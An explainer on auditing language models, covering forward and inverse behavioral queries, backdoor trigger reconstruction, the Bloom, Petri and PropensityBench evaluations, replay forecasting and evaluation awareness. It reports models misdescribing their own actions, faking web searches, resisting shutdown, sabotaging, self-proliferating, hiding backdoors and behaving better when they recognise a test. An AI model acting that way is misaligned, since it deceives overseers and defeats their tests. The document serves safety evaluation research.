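# Forward and Inverse Behavioral Queries in Auditing AI Models

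## The two questions an auditor can ask

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Given an input x, the model assigns a probability p(y|x) to every possible output y, and each run draws one output from that distribution. It builds the output one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The input, or prompt, may be a single question or a long conversation with documents pasted into it. An auditor tries to learn which inputs lead the model to do something it should not.

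To count how often a model does something, an auditor needs a precise definition of "something". *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a behavior as a function B that returns 1 if an output shows the behavior, such as giving working instructions for making chlorine gas, and 0 if it does not. The elicitation probability of a prompt x, written P(B|x), is the chance that one output sampled from that prompt shows the behavior. This probability is often small but not zero. Jones and colleagues found that prompts the model nearly always refuses can still yield harmful instructions if someone samples them often enough.

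The judge is whatever computes B. It can be a person, a program that looks for a pattern of characters, or a second language model that checks the output against a written description. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a stricter judge that flags borderline answers raises the measured rate of harm even though the model hasn't changed.

### Forward and inverse queries

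In a forward query, the auditor fixes the input and asks about the behavior, for example what the model does when a user asks for help with a forged invoice. For a single prompt x, the answer is P(B|x), the probability that the model shows behavior B. For a distribution D of prompts, such as all the requests customers send in a week, the answer is the average of P(B|x) over D. The auditor can estimate either one by running the model and counting how often B occurs.

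In an inverse query, the auditor chooses a behavior B and looks for inputs x that make P(B|x) high. For example, an auditor might suspect that a model sometimes writes insecure code and want to know which prompts cause it. The answer may be one prompt, a description of a class of prompts, or a distribution over prompts.

The literature has no settled names for these two questions. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, use the terms "forward problem" and "backward problem", and call the search for prompts "behavior elicitation". Their investigator agents are language models that probe another model for a behavior. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) defines the "elicitation problem" as finding, within a set of allowed prompts, the one that maximizes the expected score of the model's continuation. *Me, Myself, and π*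 (2026) uses "inverse policy introspection" for the case where the model itself must work out which hidden input led to a given output.

A model with a backdoor behaves normally on most inputs and differently when a trigger is present. For these models, Qin, Hua and colleagues use the narrower term "trigger reconstruction", which they define as recovering the trigger when the auditor already knows the behavior. They distinguish triggers that are arbitrary strings, such as "abc123" at the end of a prompt, from semantic ones, such as the fact that the year is 2028. Other researchers build scanners for backdoored models and often have to look for the trigger without knowing what behavior it causes.

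### How Bayes' rule connects them

Suppose that prompts arrive with probabilities p(x). Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a prompt x lies behind an observed instance of the behavior:

p(x|B) = P(B|x) p(x) / P(B)

By Bayes' rule, p(x|B) = P(B|x) p(x) / P(B). P(B|x) is the forward answer for one prompt, and P(B) is the forward answer for the whole distribution, the average of P(B|x) over p(x). Because P(B) does not depend on x, p(x|B) is proportional to P(B|x) p(x), and an auditor can compare two prompts without computing P(B).

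An auditor can pose the inverse query as a search for the prompt x that maximizes P(B|x), or as a request for typical draws from the posterior p(x|B). The two can give very different answers. Suppose a string of junk characters produces the behavior 90 percent of the time but turns up once in 10²⁰ prompts, while a plain question produces it 1 percent of the time and turns up once in a million. Maximizing P(B|x) picks the junk string, but under the posterior the plain question is about a trillion times more likely to be the cause.

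Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the effect on a small Llama model in *BayesPrompt*. They hid the questions from 371 trivia question-answer pairs and used several methods to search for a prompt that yields each answer. One method, greedy coordinate gradient, swaps tokens step by step to make the answer more probable. For the answer "Sebastian Vettel", it returned a string that begins "Bin whose_copy accused Plantae.VERSION", and the model responded to it with the racing driver's name. A sampler targeting the posterior returned "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century". A model acting as judge then picked the most plausible question for each answer, choosing the sampler's 329 times and those of three competing methods 42 times in total.

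In that experiment, however, adding the prior p(x) to the gradient method's objective did not make its prompts readable when the search started from random tokens. They became readable only when the search started from a guess by a model trained to write questions from answers. Readable prompts could still be wrong. For the two sides in the First World War, the sampler produced "was the and fought in ww1 together too?", and the model replied "France".

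Fluent prompts can also be useless because they contain the text they are meant to elicit. Some of the investigators that Li and colleagues trained settled on prompts that combined "repeat after me" with the target text. Such a prompt has a high elicitation probability but shows only that the model can copy. Li and colleagues therefore rewarded variety as well as success and fluency. When the fluency and variety terms both have full weight, their training objective is the standard one for approximating the posterior.

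The version an auditor should use depends on who will write the prompts. For accidents in ordinary use, the posterior is the right target because it weights each prompt by how often people write it. But an attacker will use nonsense prompts if they work. A planted trigger may also be a nonsense string, in which case a preference for natural language steers the search away from it.

Sampling from the posterior is hard. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler version in which the prompt is fixed and the task is to sample outputs that show the behavior. On 21 tasks with a very small model, no method both used little compute and matched the true posterior faithfully. They note that the same formula extends to prompts if a second language model simulates the user and so supplies p(x).

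### What a hit proves, and what a miss proves

A single input that produces the behavior shows that the behavior exists. The auditor has to rule out a mistake by the judge, usually by repeating the run a few times and checking the result again, but later clean results don't undo the finding. Failing to find such an input doesn't show that the behavior is absent. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) made it a maxim of software engineering that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. It has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has even more possible prompts of just four tokens.

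A test that finds no failures still limits how high the failure rate can be, but only for the distribution from which the test prompts came. Kaur calculates that zero failures on 520 independent prompts put the rate below 0.57 percent with 95 percent confidence. If the behavior occurs on prompts that users send daily but the test almost never includes, the result places no limit on the failure rate in deployment. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises a similar objection to Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the situational awareness and stealth needed for scheming, that is, for covertly pursuing aims of its own. The reviewers wrote that the company had relied almost entirely on behavioral tests without arguing that such tests can support so serious a claim that a capability is absent.

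A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret, because it may have missed a behavior the model has. Kaur addresses this with a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a model known to have the behavior and recording how often it succeeds. In auditing, model organisms can serve as these controls, since researchers train them to have a known hidden behavior in order to score audit methods against the truth.

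In *AuditBench*, the largest comparison of this kind, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 model organisms, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained them not to confess. An investigator agent questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. It named the hidden behavior in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat access and in 58 percent with the best of the added tools. The agent's task was harder than an inverse query, which starts from a known behavior B, because nobody told the agent what to look for.

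Given these figures, a failed search is only weak evidence that a model lacks a hidden behavior. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has some hidden behavior, and the agent never reports that behavior in a model without it. One failed run with chat access should lower the estimate to about 39 percent, and one failed run with the best tool should lower it to about 30 percent. If the agent sometimes raises false alarms, a failed run is even weaker evidence. Repeating the search helps only to the extent that the runs are independent and the suspect model is as easy to read as the model organisms were.

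That last condition depends on the organisms themselves, which have to pass a forward test before anyone can use them in an inverse one. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, set out two rates to measure. One is the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the organism shows the behavior:

r = average of P(B|x) over prompts with the trigger

The other, r_c, is the same average over matched prompts with the trigger removed. A good organism has a high r and a low r_c. If both are high, the model has learned to misbehave whether or not the trigger is present. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), only 7 of 13 AuditBench models passed a similar screen, which required the behavior on more than half of the trigger prompts and a clear margin over an ordinary model.

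Even an organism that passes may mislead if training has damaged it. Wang and colleagues describe one that was trained to give one-word decisions about buying a car and could no longer produce any explanation when asked for one. An audit method that relies on asking for reasons will fail on such a model, and that failure is weak evidence of how the method would do on an undamaged one.

### What each question costs

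If a backdoor's trigger is a sequence of three tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible triggers. Checking one takes a single run, provided the trigger works reliably, but checking all of them at a thousand runs per second would take about 4,000 years. The forward query therefore takes little compute, while answering the inverse query by brute force is infeasible, so every practical inverse method avoids checking most of the candidates. Li and colleagues exploit this imbalance by running the model forward on many prompts, swapping each prompt with its output, and training an investigator on the reversed pairs.

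Computer scientists met the same imbalance earlier in formal verification, which mathematically proves properties of hardware and software. The forward question is whether a system satisfies a specification. Kupferman and Lustig posed the inverse question in *What Triggers a Behavior?* (2007) and called it "trigger querying". Given a finite model of a system and a behavior, the task is to find every scenario after which the system always goes on to show the behavior. For a chip with an error signal, an engineer could ask after which sequences of events the signal is on, or after which sequences it is bound to come on eventually. The second question identifies when the error signal becomes unavoidable.

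Because the system is finite, the complete answer always exists as a compact pattern that an algorithm can compute. The memory required grows with both the size of the system and the length of the specification, and is too much for many practical designs. Kupferman and Lustig therefore also defined a partial version that returns only some triggers. Their "relevant" trigger query excludes scenarios that the system can never go through, which would otherwise count as triggers for anything because no run exists to contradict them. For language models, the prior p(x) similarly gives unlikely inputs less weight rather than excluding them, since a user can in principle type any string.

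The comparison is imperfect because a trigger in their sense guarantees the behavior, whereas a prompt only makes it more or less probable. Nobody can work through the states of a large language model as they can those of a small circuit, either. In effect, auditors of language models always get the partial version.

### What the auditor is allowed to see

Dijkstra drew a practical conclusion from his multiplier: as long as a mechanism remains a black box, one can only sample it, so the way forward is to look inside. How far an auditor of a language model can do so depends on access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish these levels:

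| Access | What the auditor can use |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the auditor's choosing, and the resulting outputs |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the probabilities of output tokens |
| White-box | The full system: weights, activations (the values inside the network during a run), gradients, and the option of further training |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, the developer's own test results |

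An auditor needs only black-box access to answer a forward query. Black-box access can also work for an inverse query, by guessing prompts and checking the outputs, but the other levels of access help more here than with a forward query. Token probabilities can show that a prompt came close to triggering the behavior even when the output looks clean, and gradients indicate which change of wording would bring it closer. For reasons like these, Casper and colleagues argue that black-box methods are unreliable for finding failures that ordinary test sets miss, including backdoors.

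The evidence since then is more mixed than that argument suggests. In AuditBench, the three best tools were all black-box and used a helper model to write many varied prompts for the target. Tools that read or altered activations helped on some organisms and hurt on others. The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often failed to use good evidence from its tools, so the ranking may partly reflect the investigator's limitations.

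Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, jointly varied access, the number of queries and the size of the auditor's detection model. More queries and a larger detector mattered more than access to a classifier's internals for estimating how differently it treats two groups. Access was decisive for catching a developer who substitutes false answers. Access to one hidden layer brought most of the benefit for telling lies from honest replies in four large language models, and deeper access added little. None of the three tasks was a search for inputs, so the trade-off for inverse queries remains unmeasured.

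According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside auditors often have only black-box access to the leading models, through the same kind of programming interface that customers use, and this access remains at the developer's discretion.

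## Testing a model in chosen situations

A behavioral evaluation answers a forward query by experiment. The auditor chooses a behavior, writes or generates situations in which it might occur, samples the model's responses and has a judge mark whether each one shows the behavior. The result is the share of responses that do, ideally with a margin of error. Language models can now write the situations, play the user and mark the transcripts.

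### From a behavior to a rate

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, present a tool that builds an evaluation from a description of a behavior. The researcher writes a configuration file, the seed, which holds the description, any example transcripts and settings such as the length of the conversations. Bloom then runs through four stages:

1. In the understanding stage, a model reads the description and writes out how the behavior might come about and why it matters.
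2. In the ideation stage, a model invents scenarios that should bring the behavior out. Each has a situation, a user to simulate and a system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a model gets before a conversation starts.
3. In the rollout stage, a model plays the user and makes up the results of any software tools that the target model calls. The conversation runs until the behavior appears or the turns run out.
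4. In the judgment stage, a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly it shows the behavior.

Bloom's main output is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues measured it for 16 models on four behaviors: reinforcing a user's delusions, carrying out covert sabotage when instructed, resisting shutdown, and favoring itself when asked to be a neutral judge. Bloom ranked four Claude models on self-favoring bias in much the same order as Anthropic's earlier test had, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the least biased. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more lowered its bias, because it more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own entry.

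Bloom measures a forward rate, the average of P(B|x) for a behavior B over a distribution D of situations x. It resembles a method for inverse queries because the researcher starts with B and an ideation model writes the situations in D to produce it. In one suite of 50 conversations, an ordinary Claude model showed a worrying degree of emotional bonding in 40 percent, particularly when the user seemed isolated and vulnerable. Every scenario came from a seed about emotional bonding, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model does this in ordinary use.

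Even as a statement about D, the 40 percent is uncertain. The usual 95 percent interval for a rate p from n independent trials is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a behavior appears in 40 percent of 50 conversations, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 26 to 54 percent. With 300 conversations, the number Gupta and colleagues ran for each model and behavior in their main benchmark, it would run from about 34 to 46 percent. These intervals assume that the conversations are independent, but variants of one scenario are not. With Bloom's diversity setting at 0.2, a suite of 50 conversations contains only ten distinct scenarios in five versions each. If outcomes within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 50 conversations carry as much information as 50/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 17, independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 16 to 64 percent.

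Statistical intervals don't account for the auditor's choice of tools. Gupta and colleagues gave the same scenarios to four rollout models, which play the user, and compared how well each exposed a model organism that grows more cheerful as a conversation goes on. The organism scored about one point higher than an ordinary model when GPT-5 played the user, and about six points higher with the other three. An auditor who had used only GPT-5 would have concluded that the trait was barely present.

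This is why the comparison with model organisms is useful. Gupta and colleagues made ten of them by giving Claude models secret instructions, and Bloom scored nine clearly higher than their ordinary counterparts. The tenth was told to promote itself, but the transcripts showed that the ordinary model already did so about as much. Rankings of models stayed fairly stable when the researchers changed the number of examples or the length of the conversations, but less so when they changed how much the evaluating model reasoned. Sonnet 4.5 was rated least biased in nearly every configuration, so that finding is more reliable than any single percentage.

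### Broad exploration and forced choices

Bloom needs a behavior to start from, while Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is for auditors who want to see which behaviors appear. An auditor model receives a seed instruction of about a paragraph, such as a built-in one about flattering a user in a manic episode. It invents the user, writes the system prompt and holds a conversation of up to 30 turns with the target. If the target resists, the auditor model can return to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model then scores each transcript on up to 38 built-in dimensions, and the software includes more than 170 seeds, according to *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for the current tool.

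Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) gives results for models current that January. Two auditor models each ran 181 seeds against every target, and three judges scored the resulting 362 transcripts per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. It often took actions nobody had asked for and misdescribed them when questioned.

Anthropic warns that these scores are mainly useful for comparing models. Their absolute size depends on what share of the seeds could plausibly bring out a given behavior, and that share is largely arbitrary. If half the seeds invited deception instead of a tenth, every model's deception score would rise even though the models hadn't changed. The ability to rewind adds to the problem, because the auditor keeps the lines of questioning that work and drops those that don't, which few ordinary users would do.

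Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the results don't depend on a company that sells models. The latest version, Petri 3.0, separates the auditor from the target so that users can modify each one. It also incorporates Bloom, so a typical audit can use Petri to find a behavior and Bloom to measure it.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) fixes far more of the situation in advance. It tests which of two tools an agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, will use. Both tools can complete the task, but one is harmful, and the instructions name it, describe the damage it would do and warn against using it. The safe tool then returns error messages that attribute the failure to the system behind it, while other messages put the agent under growing pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. The tools are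 simulated, so the agent can choose the harmful one without having any dangerous ability.

The benchmark has 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI system copying or deploying itself without permission). Combining each scenario with six kinds of pressure gives 5,874 tasks. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool 79.0 percent of the time, the highest rate of the models tested. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tools innocuous names without changing their descriptions or warnings, the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent.

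The renaming result is the more informative of the two because only one thing changed between the conditions, so the difference can be attributed to it. The 79.0 percent comes from a setup in which the safe route never works. It is strong evidence that the model will take the harmful route when blocked and pressured, but real tasks rarely combine those conditions. The benchmark is also somewhat less precise than its size suggests, because its 5,874 tasks are six versions each of 979 scenarios. However, a program can check which tool the agent called, so the result depends little on a judge's opinion.

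### What zero failures rules out

Many safety tests find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate with at least a 5 percent chance of producing no failures is found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives about 3/n when n is large. After zero failures in 10,000 prompts, we can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 0.03 percent. Kaur's figure of 0.57 percent for 520 prompts comes from the same equation.

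On a service that handles 10 million prompts a day, a failure rate of 0.03 percent would mean 3,000 failures daily. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the auditor would need about 30 million prompts without a failure, all drawn from the same distribution as the service's traffic.

The bound also depends on someone noticing any failure in the sample. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, calculate that a failure with a rate of 0.003 percent has a 95 percent chance of occurring at least once in 100,000 conversations. An auditor could still miss that one case. Researchers at OpenAI allowed for this when they looked for new kinds of misbehavior in about 700,000 real responses. They assumed their audit would reliably find a new type only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten such types. Under those assumptions,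 they could rule out rates above about 0.003 percent, roughly seven times the limit that the simple formula gives for 700,000 clean responses.

### When most of the flags are false

A judge that makes few mistakes can still be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose that 0.1 percent of a model's outputs show some behavior. The judge catches 90 percent of those cases, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless outputs, which is its false-positive rate. In 100,000 outputs the results would be as follows:

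| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the behavior | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Does not show it | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged outputs, about 8 percent, show the behavior. An auditor who used the flagged share as the rate of the behavior would report 1.1 percent, eleven times the true rate. If the true rate were 30 percent, more than 97 percent of the same judge's flags would be correct, so this problem affects high elicitation rates like Bloom's less than rates measured on ordinary traffic.

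If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, the true rate follows from the flagged share q:

true rate = (q − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With the numbers above, the formula recovers the true rate of 0.1 percent. But when a behavior is rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can badly distort the result. If the auditor assumes 0.9 percent when the actual false-positive rate is 1 percent, the formula gives 0.21 percent, about twice the true rate of the behavior. If the auditor assumes 1.1 percent, the result is slightly below zero.

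Estimating a judge's false-positive rate precisely takes thousands of hand-labeled harmless outputs. Gupta and colleagues labeled 40 transcripts by hand and found that the scores of their best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. This correlation supports using the judge to tell mild cases from severe ones. But even if all 40 transcripts had been harmless and the judge had flagged none, its false-positive rate could have been as high as 7 percent.

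A second check of every flagged output helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the example, an independent check with the same error rates would keep 81 of the 90 real cases and about 10 of the 999 false ones, so 89 percent of the remaining flags would be real. Running the same judge again may not help at all. Gupta and colleagues scored 50 transcripts five times each and found that Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, so it would repeat its mistakes too. GPT-5's scores varied much more between readings.

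### Situations nobody thought to write

Even a perfect judge can't assess how a model behaves in a situation the test leaves out. In Bloom and Petri, a model generates the situations from a seed written by a person, and both tend to favor certain kinds of situations. When Gupta and colleagues asked models for politically charged questions to test for bias, Grok 4 wrote more left-leaning questions than any other model, while GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones. Anthropic added 70 seeds in Petri 2.0 to cover more kinds of behavior, and describes most of the work of writing seeds as brainstorming. Brainstorming more seeds makes a test broader, but it doesn't make the situations representative of what users do.

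One remedy is to take the situations from users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested a way to forecast a new model's misbehavior from real ChatGPT conversations. They cut off each conversation between a user and an older model after a randomly chosen user message, and had the newer model write the next response. A judge marked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the share of responses with each kind was the forecast of its rate after release. In this forward query, D is the set of contexts that users created with the older model.

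The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The analysis was retrospective for the three earlier releases, but for GPT-5.4 the team settled its final forecasts after the release and before looking at the real rates. Because OpenAI could measure the same behaviors in real use, Williams and colleagues could check their forecasts, which is seldom possible with an invented test. They compared replay with OpenAI's existing test on "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The existing test covered only forbidden content, such as hate speech. Among those behaviors whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between releases, the challenging prompts predicted the direction of change in 7 of 13 cases, close to chance, and replay did so in 12 of 13.

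Replay did less well against a simple baseline, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the two methods were about equally accurate overall. Replay was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially. It is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

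Replay's worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Still, an automated audit of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

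However, forecasts can be accurate even when the judge is wrong. Williams and colleagues used the same judge on replayed and real responses, so if it wrongly flagged a certain kind of harmless answer, it would do so both times, and the two numbers would still agree. At rates of a few cases per 100,000, false flags could make up much of both numbers unless the judge is very precise.

Outside auditors have no access to a company's traffic, but they can replay public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that users of a free chatbot agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. For five OpenAI models, 95 percent of the estimated rates were within about a factor of 11 of the real ones. That is a wide margin, but the rates span a factor of about 10,000. The estimates were much worse for failures connected with agents, such as false statements about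 having used a tool, because WildChat is mostly short chats.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies by how often a judge found anything wrong with their WildChat responses, and compared this ranking with one based on Petri. For the 11 models in both, the rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. This is surprising, because Petri's scenarios are supposed to probe dramatic failures such as deception and resistance to oversight, whereas WildChat consists of everyday requests. Everyday conduct may predict conduct in extreme situations. Sheahan and Carroll point out that common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, may instead account for much of Petri's overall score. They don't know which explanation is right. If it is the second, a good overall Petri score is weaker evidence that a model avoids dramatic failures than it appears.

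Replaying an agent's work is harder because its actions change things outside the conversation. It isn't safe to give an unreleased model access to live systems, and the original files may no longer exist. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools and gave it the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. They then showed a third model a real and a simulated continuation and asked which was real. The third model mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the simulator didn't have the extra material, that rate was only 11.6 percent.

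Companies also turn known failures into tests. OpenAI paused its internal deployment of a model that works on long tasks after incidents occurred, then built adversarial evaluations from the failures it had seen. Improving the model's results on these evaluations led to safer behavior in production. Such tests can match the length and complexity of real work, but they cover only failures that somebody has already noticed. OpenAI also has AI judges read real conversations and diagnose what went wrong, and they find some faults that the users appear to have missed.

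Replay can still miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a replay of one million, so auditors have to extrapolate its rate rather than count occurrences. Old conversations also don't show how users will use abilities that the old model lacked. And a sleeper agent, a model with a dormant backdoor, will pass any replay in which the trigger doesn't occur.

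### How often models recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in real use, which makes the model look safer than it is. A model can also look less safe than it is if it misbehaves in a test because it recognizes that the situation is not real.

The simplest way to measure a model's ability to recognize tests is to show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this in *EvalDetectBench* with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They report AUROC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen test transcript higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three closed-model families the newest model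 scored highest.

The answers depend heavily on how the question is phrased. When Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind transcripts from a software benchmark, it labeled at most 5 percent of them as tests, but it labeled more than 89 percent as tests when they asked about the transcripts' origin. They also found that conversations written by Claude models looked more like real use to every model they tried. A study that mixes real conversations from several companies' models can therefore rank models wrongly.

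Williams and colleagues compared tests of one model, GPT-5.2, with its real traffic. For one measure, a separate copy of the model read each transcript and classified it. The other measures came from monitors that read the chain of thought, the reasoning text the model writes before it answers. These monitors looked for statements that the situation was a test of alignment and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how the model's overseers will check or score its work.

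| Measure | Alignment tests | Real ChatGPT traffic |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model classifies the transcript as a test | at least 98.9% | 5.4% |
| The reasoning considers the oversight process | 62–76% | 0.12% |
| The reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |

Replayed conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic on all three measures. The copy seemed to rely mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file named "solution.py". Many of its false alarms in real traffic came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

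The last row of the table shows why a search for explicit statements isn't enough. GPT-5.2 can identify nearly every test when asked, but in most runs it doesn't mention that it is being tested. Other models mention it even less. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that leading models remarked that they might be in a test, but at an extremely low rate. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports rates below 5 percent in every condition for 11 of 15 models. Some Claude models make such statements far more often. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate rose from 20 to 80 percent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

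A model's activations can contain information that doesn't appear in its outputs. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked in six open models for information about whether a prompt was a test. They computed a direction in each model's activations from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a test or real use. Readings along this direction separated benchmark questions from real user prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs showed no sign of evaluation awareness, and the prompts with the most test-like readings were hardly more likely than others to produce a remark about testing. The benchmark questions and user prompts also differed in topic and length, so part of the separation may reflect those differences.

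Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned because the model so often stated that it was being tested. Developers have responded by making tests more realistic. In Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and edited the seeds to include concrete names, places and background. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47 percent in how often Claude models stated that they were being tested.

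According to Meridian Labs, Petri 3.0's Dish add-on runs the target inside the same software as in real use, with its real system prompt and tools, and the auditor plays only the human user. Anthropic has also given Petri's auditor a library of real system prompts to copy or adapt, which made audits for cheating on tasks more realistic.

This approach is limited because some cues are inherent to the test. A scenario that tests whether a model will abuse secret information has to give it secret information, which is itself unusual. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that in scenarios about agents going against their instructions, the plausibility of the task affects evaluation awareness more than the realism of the setting. If that holds generally, making settings more realistic will leave much of the problem unsolved.

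### Whether recognition changes behavior

A model could recognize every test and act no differently. Evaluation awareness biases a result only if it affects conduct, and a short calculation shows how the two combine. Suppose that a model treats a share a of test inputs as tests, and also mistakes a share b of real inputs for tests. It misbehaves at rate t when it takes the situation for a test and at rate d when it takes it for real. If the situations are otherwise alike, then

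real rate − measured rate = (a − b)(d − t)

When asked, GPT-5.2 classified about 99 percent of tests and 5 percent of real situations as tests, which gives a = 0.99 and b = 0.05. Suppose a model with these values misbehaves 2 percent of the time when it believes a situation is real (d = 0.02) and 1 percent of the time when it believes it is being tested (t = 0.01). It will then misbehave in 1.01 percent of tests and 1.95 percent of real situations. If d and t are equal, the test is accurate however easily the model recognizes it. These values of a and b are probably too far apart, since a model that can recognize a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested.

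The best evidence on d − t comes from experiments that change the model's recognition but keep the situation the same. Researchers can do this by steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction in a model's activations while it runs. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had become much more active during alignment training, including one for fake or suspicious content. With that feature suppressed, the model said far less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites other steering experiments in which changing a model's sense of being tested altered how readily it complied with harmful requests.

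Steering is imprecise, though. A feature for suspicious content may also help a model notice a scam or a malicious request, so suppressing the feature might in itself make the model behave worse. Strong steering can also damage a model. Heidari and colleagues found that it made one of their models return empty answers. The experiments show that d and t can differ, but the size of the change under steering isn't a reliable measure of how much they differ.

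More realistic tests have given contrary results. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, evaluation awareness fell, but most models misbehaved about as often as before. Several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After inspecting the results by hand, Anthropic found that this was likely because some models missed the opportunity for misconduct, which the more realistic scenarios hid among ordinary material. Because the changes made the opportunity harder to notice as well as reducing awareness, they could have masked a real increase in misbehavior. In one of Bloom's tests of self-preference, Gupta and colleagues removed the transcripts that scored high for awareness, lack of realism or invalidity, and the measured rate rose only slightly.

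*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* includes a similar check. Its main finding is a difference between cues from the user and cues from a tool. Models were more likely to mention testing when the cue came from the user, so awareness of being tested might have explained the difference. But the difference remained, and in some models grew, after the researchers excluded the transcripts their judge had flagged for awareness. Such checks can miss models that recognize a test without mentioning it, so they can't fully rule out that awareness affects the results.

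An average effect near zero can also hide effects that cancel out. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* groups statements from one open model, Qwen3-32B, by what the model said was being tested. When it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. A test that prompts both kinds of reasoning could show little overall change even though each kind affects the model's answers.

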